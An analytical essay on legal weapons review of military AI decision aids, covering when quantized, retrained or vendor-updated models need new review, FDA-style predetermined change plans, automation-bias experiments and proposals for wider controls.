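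Under the lifecycle view, the approval depends on continuing evidence that the system still behaves as it did when lawyers approved it. The engineer, or the command that ordered the conversion, would have to compare the copy with the original before Tuesday and record the result. The brigade could not rely on the approval without this comparison, but if the two versions performed alike, the lawyers might need only a few minutes to confirm the approval.

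The Lieber Institute piece on field-modified weapons takes a position between these two. It argues that lawyers should not presume a modified weapon to be new, but that someone, possibly a legal adviser in the field, should carefully evaluate each modification before use. A full review at national level follows only if the alteration raises doubt about the weapon's legality. The doubt is obvious for a shell that scatters small bombs, but an adviser cannot see what quantization has changed in a model, so the absence of doubt may only mean that nobody has tested it.

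Buchan's own account of the first review supports placing the burden on those who make the change. He writes that technical experts must satisfy reviewers that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict it to defensive purposes or stable environments, or require direct human control at all times. It would be odd to demand this evidence for the original model but assume it still applies after an engineer has changed nearly all the model's weights.

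The most defensible position therefore combines Buchan's reading of "new" with the evidence required under the lifecycle view. Lawyers would carry out a new review only after a material change, but whoever changed the system would first have to show that the change was not material. Article 36 does not state this requirement, but a state can hardly fulfil its duty to review new systems if it cannot tell when an old one has become new. This approach would move much of the work from the lawyers to the testers, who may be just as short of time.

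Users also need to know what the lawyers approved. At the 2023 meeting of experts in Sydney, some participants wanted the users of an autonomous weapon and their legal advisers to understand the conditions under which it had been reviewed, according to the meeting's report, as quoted by Buchan. They could then tell whether a new situation required another review or only ordinary legal advice on an operation. For a decision aid, the approval would have to give the model's tested error rates and name its exact version, because a brigade that knows only the product's name cannot tell whether its copy is the one that passed.

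### Function and performance

People who agree on who must produce the evidence could still disagree about what "material" means. One test depends on what someone altered, in particular the system's function or intended use. Buchan's examples fit this test. So does Belgium's practice, described in an ICRC blog post (2016), of reviewing a weapon again when a modification alters its function. The other test depends on what the system now does, including how often it makes mistakes. The *Tallinn Manual*'s reference to operational effects suggests this second test, as do the "performance parameters" in the Lieber Institute piece.

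For most older weapons the tests give the same answer. A shell changed to scatter small bombs, for example, has both a new function and new effects. The tests can give different answers for a quantized model because its purpose stays the same while its performance may change. The 4-bit copy is still meant to find rocket launchers and present them to an officer, so a lawyer who considers only function and intended use would not review it again, but one who considers performance cannot decide until testers have compared the copy with the original.

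The number of altered weights is also not enough to decide whether a system needs a new review. Quantization changes almost every weight, but the rounding errors may largely cancel out and leave the list of vehicles flagged as launchers unchanged. An operator who lowers the score needed to flag a vehicle from 0.90 to 0.60 changes one setting and no weights, yet the list could become several times longer. A rule based on the amount of technical change could therefore require legal review of a harmless quantization but miss the serious change to the threshold.

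An engineer can usually apply the function test in advance, without a laboratory. But it would miss a new version that mistakes twice as many civilian lorries for launchers, which is the kind of change that matters for distinction. A performance test is therefore better for software whose main legal risk is error.

It is also harder to apply. Testers need enough examples to tell a real difference from chance. If the original wrongly lists 2 per cent of civilian lorries and the copy 3.5 per cent, a test on 200 lorries would produce about four errors for the original and seven for the copy, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Somebody also has to decide how large a difference is material, and none of these lawyers offers a figure.

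A system's errors can also change while its overall error rate stays the same. Suppose the original and the copy each wrongly list 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles. The original's errors are all timber lorries, but the copy's include six ambulances. A tester who reported only the error rates would find no change. A lawyer would surely want to know about the ambulances, since humanitarian law gives medical vehicles special protection.

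### Four changes to the same decision aid

The two tests can be applied to four changes that an army might make or receive after lawyers approve an aid that lists rocket launchers.

| Change | Judged by function and intended use | Judged by performance |
|---|---|---|
| New chip | No new review, unless staff also use the aid differently | New review if a comparison shows a material difference |
| 4-bit version | No new review | New review if a comparison shows a material difference |
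| Fine-tuning on theatre data | New review if the aid now looks for a new kind of target | Testing in every case, and a new review if the errors change materially |
| Vendor's silent update | No new review, unless the vendor has changed what the aid does | Unknown until someone repeats the tests |

A new chip may affect the people who use the aid, even though it looks like the least important of the four changes. The weights are the same, and differences in rounding should matter mainly for vehicles that score very close to the threshold, so testers could begin with those. But a faster chip may leave people less time to check each entry. If the old machine listed 10 vehicles an hour and the new one lists 60, an officer who works alone has one minute for each entry instead of six. An accuracy test would miss this, because the aid may be exactly as accurate as before. A lawyer would see the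 change only by considering how the headquarters uses the list, so performance cannot be the only test of whether a new review is needed.

If only a change in function triggers a new review, the army can install the 4-bit version immediately without checking it. If a change in performance triggers one, the army first has to run both versions on the same footage, which takes far less effort than a full legal review. If the copy performs as well as the original, including on the vehicles that matter most, there is little reason to repeat the legal review.

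Fine-tuning is different because its purpose is to change what the model does. McKee and Colclough discuss a scenario in which tanks are disguised with tyres. Engineers could fine-tune the model on pictures of such tanks so that it recognises them. Its function would still be to find tanks, and it would probably find more of them. But it might also begin to mistake farm trailers that carry tyres for tanks, so finding more tanks is not enough to show that the change is harmless. The engineers would also have to test the model on civilian vehicles, including types that were not in the new pictures.

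If the engineers also train the model to pick out people who carry radio antennas, both tests require a new review, because an aid that listed vehicles now lists people, some of whom may be journalists or aid workers. Pump Court Chambers, a group of British barristers, similarly argues that using a system against a different class of target can raise the legal questions again. The barristers are right on this point, although they offer to advise arms companies on this subject and so have an interest in finding many occasions for review.

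An unannounced update by the vendor is the hardest of the four to deal with. Suppose the army reaches the model through a company's service, and the company replaces it overnight with a version it considers better. The product keeps its name and the screen looks the same. The army cannot apply either test, because nobody there knows the model has changed.

Pump Court Chambers recommends that developers keep change logs and, with each update, supply evidence of compliance. A ministry could then see what the developer had changed and start its review from the developer's tests. It would still need to check whether those tests cover its own use, since a developer with many customers may have tested the new version mostly on office work.

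The American requirement that vendors not "materially modify" a system without the government's knowledge and approval would also help, but it depends on the same disputed term. A company that judges materiality by function could treat a more accurate model with the same purpose as a routine improvement and not report it. The army could protect itself by requiring in the contract notice of every new version, whether or not the company considers it material. It could also run the same few hundred test images through the service each morning and compare the answers with the previous day's and with those of the version its lawyers approved.

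## Proposals to make review faster or to approve changes in advance

Comparing every new version with the one lawyers approved takes time, and a unit in combat may have only a few hours. Some writers accept the duty to review but think the procedure is too slow and leaves too much to one central office. They would move lawyers closer to the front line or into the companies that build the weapons. Lawyers could also approve certain changes in advance.

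### Tyres on tanks

In May 2025, lawyers and technical experts at an American symposium worked through a scenario in which an enemy disguises its tanks with tyres. An autonomous targeting system no longer recognises the tanks, and engineers may have only hours to update it before the enemy tries another disguise. McKee and Colclough described the scenario that November in a post for the Lieber Institute.

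The failure is more a military problem than a legal one. A weapon that doesn't recognise a tank won't attack it, and humanitarian law doesn't require an army to hit every tank. The legal risk comes from retraining the model, which may then treat tyres as a sign of armour. Many farmers use old tyres to weigh down the plastic sheets over their silage, and the retrained model might classify those heaps as tanks. The army is therefore in a hurry to field the new version, but its lawyers have good reason to check it.

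If an update substantially changes a weapon's use or effects, the US Army's National Security Law Division has to write a new legal opinion, unless the Judge Advocate General has designated another office for that system. McKee and Colclough call this process a "single point of failure" that cannot keep up with the pace of innovation seen in Ukraine. Suppose engineers take six hours to update a weapon to recognise tanks covered in tyres, and the review takes three weeks. By then the enemy may have switched to hay bales. Until the opinion arrives, the commander has to choose between using the old version, which misses tanks, and using the update without legal approval.

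McKee and Colclough's case is mostly a forecast of what will happen once autonomous weapons are common and soldiers can alter them easily. They do not report how long reviews take or describe an update that arrived too late because of a review. W. Hays Parks knew of no backlog in his years as a reviewer. The forecast is plausible, but it does not show how much time a reform would save.

One of three proposed remedies is to let a unit's own legal adviser do the first review. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers experiment with a weapon, and the National Security Law Division would write the final opinion after the army had bought the weapon. During combat operations, lower levels of command would get more approval power. A local lawyer may know things that a distant office does not, such as whether nearby farms have heaps of tyres.

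But a brigade's lawyer usually lacks technical support. Checking a retrained model requires testers, labelled footage of civilian vehicles and a copy of the old version for comparison. McKee and Colclough do not say who would supply these. Without them, the lawyer has to rely on the engineers who made the update, and those engineers are in a hurry and may work for the same commander.

Another remedy is to give theatre commands, which each cover a whole region, authority over some categories of review. For example, central lawyers could review a base system and theatre lawyers could review later modifications. McKee was the senior lawyer of US Army Europe and Africa when the post appeared, so he knows what such a command needs, though his own office might gain authority.

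A theatre command can provide a few testers more easily than a brigade can. However, if each command approves its own changes as minor, the European and Pacific versions of the same product might gradually diverge. Central lawyers could limit this by requiring every theatre to compare its new versions with the base system.

The remaining remedy is a review board at the National Security Law Division that could set priorities and fast-track critical cases, using AI-based screening to sort requests. This might be the easiest of the three to introduce, but it would only reduce the wait before a review begins. If testers need two days to compare two models, even the most urgent case would still take two days. Screening also depends on how the applicant describes a change, so one described as "the same model in a smaller file" would probably get low priority.

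### Advisers inside defence firms

In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) propose that the United States and other NATO members place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, so that engineers can consult them while developing a system. Review would then run alongside development instead of beginning when the product is finished. The proposal is meant to help with legal review, testing and senior officials' policy approval, because all three use much of the same evidence.

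They argue that a late review leaves the buyers far behind the technology, and that any defect reviewers find forces the company to redo every version built on the faulty one. Suppose a company trains its first vehicle-recognition model on pictures that include no ambulances, then builds five more versions from it. If an army reviewer asks about ambulances only at the sixth version, the company may have to repeat most of the work, whereas an adviser on site at the company could have asked before it built the first.

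Wood and Hamilton reject the simpler option of cutting review. Reducing paperwork does not shorten the tests, and testing a model can take longer than developing the next one. Testers cannot safely skip the new version, because a small change in the training data can alter a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret. Wood and Hamilton also point out that many rules that look unnecessary were adopted after accidents, some of them fatal.

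Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, similarly argue that the software industry's habit of releasing products quickly and correcting errors with updates is more acceptable for commercial products whose faults endanger nobody. An error in a target list may kill people before it is corrected.

The main objection to embedded advisers is that they may lose their independence. Someone who spends a year with a company's engineers may come to share their view of the product, or may hope for a job there. The closest evidence comes from the Secretary of Defense Executive Fellows programme, which sends American officers to work in companies. According to the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, 43 per cent of the fellows worked for a government contractor at some point after leaving the military.

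That figure does not show that the programme changed anyone's judgement. Many retired officers work for contractors, so the fellows would need to be compared with similar officers who never took part. The fellows were also not reviewing weapons. But the risk is serious enough that advisers should have no part in the formal review of a product they worked on.

Companies would also consult the advisers at their own discretion. This avoids another layer of oversight, and engineers may speak more openly to someone who cannot block their product, but a careless company can ignore the adviser. Assaad and Dorsey want states to demand that companies prove legal compliance before states buy anything. An army could combine the two approaches, with the adviser helping the company prepare the evidence that the contract requires. Neither measure would help much with the tyres if the army's own engineers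 retrain the model at the front, far from the company and its adviser.

### A list of permitted changes

Approving changes in advance would deal with that case more directly. Lawyers would approve a base system and a list of changes that engineers could make later. For each change, the approval would specify the tests that the new version must pass and the results that would send it back to the lawyers. A unit could immediately use any version that passed.

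No state appears to have published a scheme for weapons that combines a list of changes with tests and pass marks. McKee and Colclough's idea of reviewing a base system comes close, but a theatre lawyer would still examine each modification. The policy approval under Directive 3000.09 is also similar, because it remains valid after changes that stay within its scope, but it does not set a particular test for each change.

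Approving a list of changes in advance seems compatible with Article 36, because the treaty's wording does not prevent a reviewer from assessing a range of versions at once. But the reviewer has to know what the range contains. A list that permitted "software improvements" would be too vague, because it would cover weapons that nobody had thought of at the time of the review.

Suppose the base system is an aid that lists likely rocket launchers and wrongly includes 20 of every 1,000 civilian lorries. An approval might contain the following entries (the figures are invented).

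| Permitted change | Test before use | Result that sends it back to the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to 4 bits | Run both versions on the same footage, using the machine that the unit will use | More than 25 false alarms per 1,000 lorries, or any additional ambulance on the list |
| Retraining on new disguises | Use the same footage, plus recent local pictures of civilian vehicles and farm equipment | The same limits, or a list so long that officers have less than two minutes for each entry |
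| New make of drone camera | Film the same places with the old and new cameras | The same limits, or a kind of mistake that the approved version did not make |

The list of changes approved in advance would exclude any new kind of target and any use without an officer's check, so those would always need a new review.

### Plans for changing medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, already approves changes to AI software this way. It proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what manufacturers should submit. A manufacturer with an authorised plan can make changes that would otherwise require a new application, provided it follows the plan.

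Each plan has three parts. In the first, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. The changes can include retraining a model on new patient data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or running the software on different compatible hardware. An army would face similar changes when it retrains a model on local imagery, buys a new drone camera or replaces a chip. The manufacturer must also specify whether a change will reach every device or only some, such as those at one hospital. An army's equivalent would be a version for a single brigade.

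The second part is a protocol for making and testing each change. It covers the data, retraining, tests and pass marks, and the procedure for installing updates and informing users. The third part is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will keep the device safe.

Changes made under the plan must not alter the device's intended use. If a new version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer cannot rely on the plan and will probably need a new authorisation. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks an injunction or the seizure of its devices. Changing the plan generally requires another application. If the FDA is satisfied with a device but not with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. Weapons lawyers could likewise approve a base system without approving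 the proposed list of changes.

The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these three parts. It does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of a model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out. The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to purely military systems, also requires no new assessment for changes that a provider defined in advance. But the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. Armies would face the same problem, since "retraining on theatre data" could mean adding a hundred new pictures or producing an almost entirely new model.

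*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only CT scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcibly breathe out. When any of this information is missing, the software uses the first version.

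The researchers, some of them affiliated with the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The first version identified 34 of the 83, and the second identified 37. Of the 217 patients without the disease, the first correctly classified 188 and the second 191. These differences could be due to chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. The manufacturer had to show that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse, a margin set in advance. At the unfavourable end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, the new version would have identified 1.2 percentage points fewer of the patients with the disease, which is well within that margin.

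### What armies could adopt

The most useful feature for an army is that reviewers set the pass mark before a new version exists, so a commander who urgently needs an update cannot argue for a more generous limit. This also makes a brigade lawyer's job easier. Central testers would already have chosen the footage and the limits, so the lawyer would need someone to run the test but would not have to design it.

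Fibresolve's developers compared the new version with the originally authorised one. Armies could do the same to prevent a slow decline over many small updates, but they would need a reliable record of approvals. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that a fielded system may diverge from the one that was reviewed, and proposes a log that ties each approval to a named officer.

Keeping the intended use fixed is harder for an army. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a shift in use can take a system outside its original review. They give the example of Project Maven, an American system first used to analyse video. Operators experimented with it, and it was later used for targeting. A list of permitted software changes would not cover such a shift.

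The medical margin of 10 percentage points would be far too generous. If the launcher aid starts with 20 false alarms per 1,000 lorries, that margin would allow 120, so the laptop version, with 35, would pass. An army would need a much narrower margin, and therefore more test images to show that a new version stays within it.

Medical testers also have better evidence of the right answer than military testers do. Surgical pathology supported the diagnosis of 94.7 per cent of the Fibresolve patients. After an air strike, the target may be a burnt wreck in enemy-held territory, and nobody may ever examine the vehicles the software left off the list. Military testers can label practice footage accurately, but they often cannot find out how well an updated model performed in recent fighting.

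The FDA's system is also more open to outsiders. The agency recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, and it maintains a database of adverse events. The database has a serious gap because gradual declines in accuracy are not reportable, according to *AEGIS*, an article on the regulation of medical AI. Armed forces do not appear to publish anything comparable for AI errors. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic lawmakers wrote to American defence officials about operations in which AI may have contributed to mistakes. Such a letter may start an inquiry, but it cannot replace a regular record that shows reviewers which permitted changes went wrong.

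An army has good reason to keep its own list secret, because the enemy could learn from a published list which disguises the software was not tested on. Only people inside the government would then be able to check the plan. An inspector or testing office outside the chain of command could provide some of the scrutiny that medical devices get from the public.

### Effects that nobody listed

AI used in hospitals must handle changing scanners and different patients, but it rarely faces anyone trying to deceive it. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, warn that a recognition system may lead people to use disguises and decoys. If an enemy learned that a retrained model associated tyres with tanks, it could scatter tyre-covered decoys near villages to draw fire or waste its opponent's ammunition. Tests on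 earlier footage would not include these decoys.

The main objection to approval in advance is that a list of tests can miss effects that nobody foresaw. Reviewers might permit retraining on disguised tanks and test for mistakes with lorries, buses and ambulances, but never think of silage heaps. The updated system could then pass every test and still be dangerous because it mistakes silage heaps for tanks. Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble data that cover every aspect of a battlefield, so a longer list of test images would reduce this danger without removing it.

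A change can also cause trouble elsewhere in the system because, as Conn and colleagues explain, the components of a weapon system are linked, and an error in one can cause errors in others. Suppose the retrained model gives everything slightly higher scores, and another program uses those scores to decide which targets officers see first. Tests of the model alone might show no more false alarms than before, even though doubtful targets have moved to the top of the officers' screen. Testing the whole system would reveal this, but a plan written for the model alone might not require it.

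The objection is strong against long or vague lists but weaker against short ones. Converting a model to 4 bits is a specific operation that testers can carry out themselves before they agree to permit it. Retraining a model on a disguise that is not yet known is much less specific. Reviewers could require a person to check each target independently for the first few days after such a change, and make the permission expire if they don't receive the results.

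In the scenario of the tyre-covered tanks, advance approval could save much time. Civilian footage matters most for distinction, and testers could have prepared most of it months earlier, although nobody could have stored pictures of the new disguise. Engineers would need a few hours to add local scenes, including farms, and run the comparison. If the update failed, the unit would have to go back to the approved version, as Fibresolve does when information is missing. That version would still miss the tanks, and the commander would face heavy pressure to use the failed update anyway.

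## The view that weapons review cannot be the main safeguard

If a commander uses an update that has failed its tests, the reviewers' work has made no difference. Some critics see this as a general weakness of relying on weapons review for decision aids. The harm an aid does depends partly on how much time its users have, how far they trust it and how many proposals each of them must check, and a reviewer who examines the aid before anyone uses it learns little about these conditions. Critics also object that reviews are usually secret, and that the state that wants the aid carries them out.

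### Time, trust and workload

Suppose two headquarters use the same program to find rocket launchers. Each day, the program gives each headquarters a list of 100 suspected launchers, 10 of which are civilian lorries. Analysts in the first headquarters spend 20 minutes on each entry and catch nine of the lorries, leaving one on the list. The second headquarters has fewer analysts and an impatient commander, so its analysts spend one minute on each entry and catch four, leaving six. An accuracy test of the program would give the same result in both places.

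Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision aids can degrade the human judgement on which compliance with the law depends. It attributes this risk to automation bias, opaque models and the use of statistics in place of the qualitative judgements that humanitarian law requires. The organisation fears that protection for civilians will decline as states come to treat a probability as a legal assessment. If that happens gradually, across many tools and headquarters, a review of one product is unlikely to reveal it.

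*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a team of 20 using Maven Smart System, an American targeting system, did work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This does not prove that the smaller team checks targets less carefully, because many of the 2,000 may have spent their time finding information and passing it on. But a lawyer reviewing such a system would want to know how many of the 1,980 people it replaced had been catching mistakes.

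Analysts also cannot check what the software leaves out. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which AI highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead have only minutes of fuel left. The software selects which option reaches the commander before the commander has compared any. An officer who examines that building carefully may still never learn of a safer target nearby.

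### People, machines and rules as one system

Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown University, makes a general argument from these worries in a 2026 article, *It Takes a System*. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), Regan treats an AI-enabled weapon as a "sociotechnical system", meaning people, machines and institutional rules that produce results together. Whether the weapon complies with humanitarian law depends on the whole system. Legal review is one of nine stages in the weapon's life at which people can build in legal limits. The others include procurement, training, tactical use and a further review after deployment.

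Regan had already applied the idea to decision aids in the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025). That piece lists influences on civilian harm that an accuracy score would not capture, including the level of confidence at which an army classes someone as a militant, how far field conditions differ from the training data, and whether operators can tell when the difference has become too great.

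Regan's main example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. Crew members, who were also fighting small armed boats, reported that it was descending and sending a military one. The display gave the aircraft's altitude but not its rate of change, so the crew had to compare readings and calculate the change in their heads or by hand. An engineer had suggested displaying the rate, but the designers did not adopt the idea.

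A reviewer who checked only the radar's altitude accuracy would have found nothing wrong, but one who watched a tired crew use the display in a realistic exercise might well have noticed the problem. The case therefore supports Regan's claim that assessing the machine alone is too narrow, though it also suggests that a better review before fielding could have helped.

It is less clear who would assess the whole system, or when. If the system includes the staff, it changes with every shift, and nobody could re-examine it each time. Regan sees an advantage in spreading responsibility over many people at many stages, because no single person can guarantee control. But each of them may assume that someone else will object. A weapons review covers much less, but it gives one office a definite question to answer before the system enters service.

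### An experiment with West Point cadets

The critics assume that officers tend to defer to machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested this on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each, and had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the participant then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

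The researchers measured deference using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI.

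The researchers also classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials as "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct advice, about the same as the public's rate. This probably overstates the cadets' distrust. The 516 trials are roughly all the easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice, so the figure appears to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

The result is encouraging for armies, but officers in a headquarters could defer to the software more than the cadets did. The cadets formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a target list sees the software's recommendation first. The experiment also could not show whether people overlook things that the software fails to mention, which is Talbert's concern.

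Real decision aids should also be right far more often than advice chosen at random. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people wrongly deferred to automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who looks only at an aid's error rate would miss this effect. Suppose an update cuts false alarms from 40 per 1,000 lorries to 20, but officers now trust the aid more and catch only half of the false alarms instead of four-fifths. The number they fail to catch then rises from 8 to 10.

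The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Legal approval might have a similar effect. Relying more on a tested tool is reasonable if the tests were good, but officers who hear that lawyers and testers have approved a tool may question it less in situations the tests did not cover.

Other experiments give different answers. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two studies that found evidence of excessive trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite in tests of a replica of a real targeting aid on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when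 the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports Australian simulations in which labels from recognition software made no significant difference to decisions to shoot in simple situations.

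People's deference to a machine seems to vary with the stakes, the display and what they have heard about the tool, so the evidence does not support the claim that officers will approve whatever it proposes. A lawyer cannot look up a standard figure for deference and would need testers to measure it with the people who will use the aid.

### Reviews that outsiders cannot check

A defence ministry decides for itself whether a weapon it wants is lawful, whereas a drug company does not authorise its own medicines. The ministry has reasons to be careful, since a bad targeting tool wastes ammunition and may kill its own soldiers, but those reasons are weaker when the tool's mistakes mainly harm foreign civilians.

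Secrecy makes the problem worse. Armed forces often withhold details of their AI systems, including the training data, for national security reasons. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that this makes outside monitoring futile. She doubts that Article 36 reviews are enough for such systems but insists that decision aids should undergo them like any other weapon.

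The state may leave the assessment to its supplier. Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn that a state may place too much trust in its supplier to deliver lawful AI. If the ministry's lawyers accept the company's test results without having any of the tests repeated, the company has in effect assessed its own product, and the public sees neither the results nor the legal opinion.

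Government lawyers may still be strict when they review tools in secret, and they can examine classified evidence that no outside body would receive. But an outsider usually can't tell a strict review office from a lenient one, so the mere fact that a review took place is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

### Two proposals for wider controls

The campaign group Article 36 is named after the duty to review weapons, but its statement on decision aids, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, does not mention reviews. In it, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot call on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until there are new international rules. They want those rules to prevent such systems from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions, and to require states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm that results.

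The group also wants people to have the right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems. It is hard to see how an army would honour that right for people in enemy territory, whose data it often collects without asking. The group's proposal to require companies to protect their customers' data seems more practical.

The ICRC accepts that armies will use decision aids and wants to control how they do so. Its 16 preliminary recommendations, which it still endorses in *Frequently asked questions* (2026), include legal review as one measure among many. The ICRC considers review obligatory for aids that are part of a weapon system or of the process of using one. It suggests that states also consider reviewing every aid involved in decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice.

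Several other recommendations deal directly with the critics' concerns:

- Developers should test how people are likely to use the aid, including whether they rely on it too much, and should design displays that let users challenge the output.
- Armed forces should train users and restrict each aid to the tasks and contexts for which they have tested and reviewed it.
- Users must check the output against all other reasonably available information, and must never make it the sole basis for a legal assessment.
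- Commanders should consider deliberately slowing down at some points, a practice known as tactical patience.
- After operations, users should review how the aid performed and how people responded to it. If a serious problem appears, the armed forces should suspend the aid until they have modified, retested and reviewed it again.

The ICRC would also ban a few uses outright, including nuclear command and control, and target recommendations that feed directly into autonomous weapons that attack people.

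The two positions differ most over an officer who starts from a machine's list and checks each entry against drone footage and other intelligence. This practice could satisfy the ICRC, because the list is not the sole basis for the attack. It might still break the group's proposed rule, because the officer looks only at vehicles on the list.

A complete halt would also have drawbacks if some aids reduce civilian harm. The ICRC thinks that careful use may do so, for example by gathering information about where civilians are or helping to choose a less destructive munition. The group's halt covers only target recommendations, so it would probably still allow both uses. To the broader claim that these systems can reduce harm, the group replies that so far they have brought more attacks with little human evaluation. Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, made a similar point in *We cannot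 let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, a speech to the UN Security Council, when she recalled that promoters of chemical weapons in the First World War had presented them as more benign than artillery.

New rules on military AI are a long way off. At the first UN exchange on the subject, in June 2026, participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges, but reached no consensus. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend and that Russia opposed any binding measure. Until states agree on new rules, decision aids will operate under existing law, including whatever reviews states choose to conduct.

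### The case for keeping review at the centre

Defenders of review can answer that an approval's conditions may cover training and staffing as well as the tool. For the launcher program, lawyers could require trained analysts to spend at least 20 minutes on each entry. At 100 entries a day, that is about 33 hours of work, so the headquarters would need three analysts on 12-hour shifts. With only one analyst, it could still lawfully use the program, but could act only on the 36 entries that analyst had time to check each day.

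The evidence for training is promising but limited. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the West Point study, told Defense One (2026) that its results suggest training against automation bias could work. But the study compared cadets with civilians, not trained cadets with untrained ones. The cadets had also identified aircraft more accurately in the practice rounds (77 per cent against 52), and knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who resisted bad advice. A reviewer would do better to ask how trained users perform with the actual tool than to accept proof that they attended a course.

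Conditions also need someone to enforce them. American reviewers can only recommend such measures to other officials, and people may stop following even a binding limit of 36 entries within a week of heavy fighting. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) proposes building pauses into the software, so that a person has to review certain recommendations before anyone acts on them. A pause is harder to ignore than a line in a manual, though a person can still click through it without thinking.

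Defenders can answer the objection about secrecy by noting that a state can publish its methods without its results. Australia and the US Army have already released some of their rules. If a ministry published its full test method, outsiders could see whether it measures how users behave or only how accurate the software is. It could also report each year how many aids its lawyers had approved, restricted or rejected, without naming them, which would show whether the lawyers ever rejected any. Even so, a villager near the front would not know whether the army had followed the published method for the tool that listed his lorry.

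The best argument for review is that it happens before a decision aid is fielded. An inquiry after an attack can lead to punishment and compensation, but it cannot prevent the deaths it investigates. Faulty software can also repeat an error in every headquarters that runs it before any inquiry reports. And when responsibility is as widely spread as Regan describes, investigators may struggle to hold anyone to account. A reviewer who finds the fault can prevent all of this, provided that the fault is detectable at that stage and the ministry acts on the warning.

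### Bad reviews and the limits of any review

Better reviews could meet many of the critics' objections, which apply to reviews as states now conduct them. Testers can have real users work with the real display, at the pace the army expects in war, and measure how many errors get through. That would address much of the concern about deference and might catch a flaw like the one on the Vincennes. A review authority outside the purchasing department, with the power to repeat a supplier's tests, would reduce the problem of self-assessment. Lawyers can also treat a cut in staff as a change in use that requires a new review.

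Other objections concern decisions that commanders make separately from choosing a tool, such as how much civilian harm to accept and what confidence level the software must reach before a person goes on a list. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of Lavender's operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. The ICRC warns that a decision aid can never repair an unlawful targeting policy and will probably spread the policy's harmful effects faster and more widely. Making the software more accurate would not help, because it would then carry out the unlawful policy more efficiently.

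Shereshevsky describes a further problem that could arise even if every attack were lawful. Humanitarian law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often attacked fewer than they could because they had not found the rest. In his illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 in a day. If the army attacks most of what it finds, far more civilians may die, even though each attack on its own satisfies the rule on proportionality.

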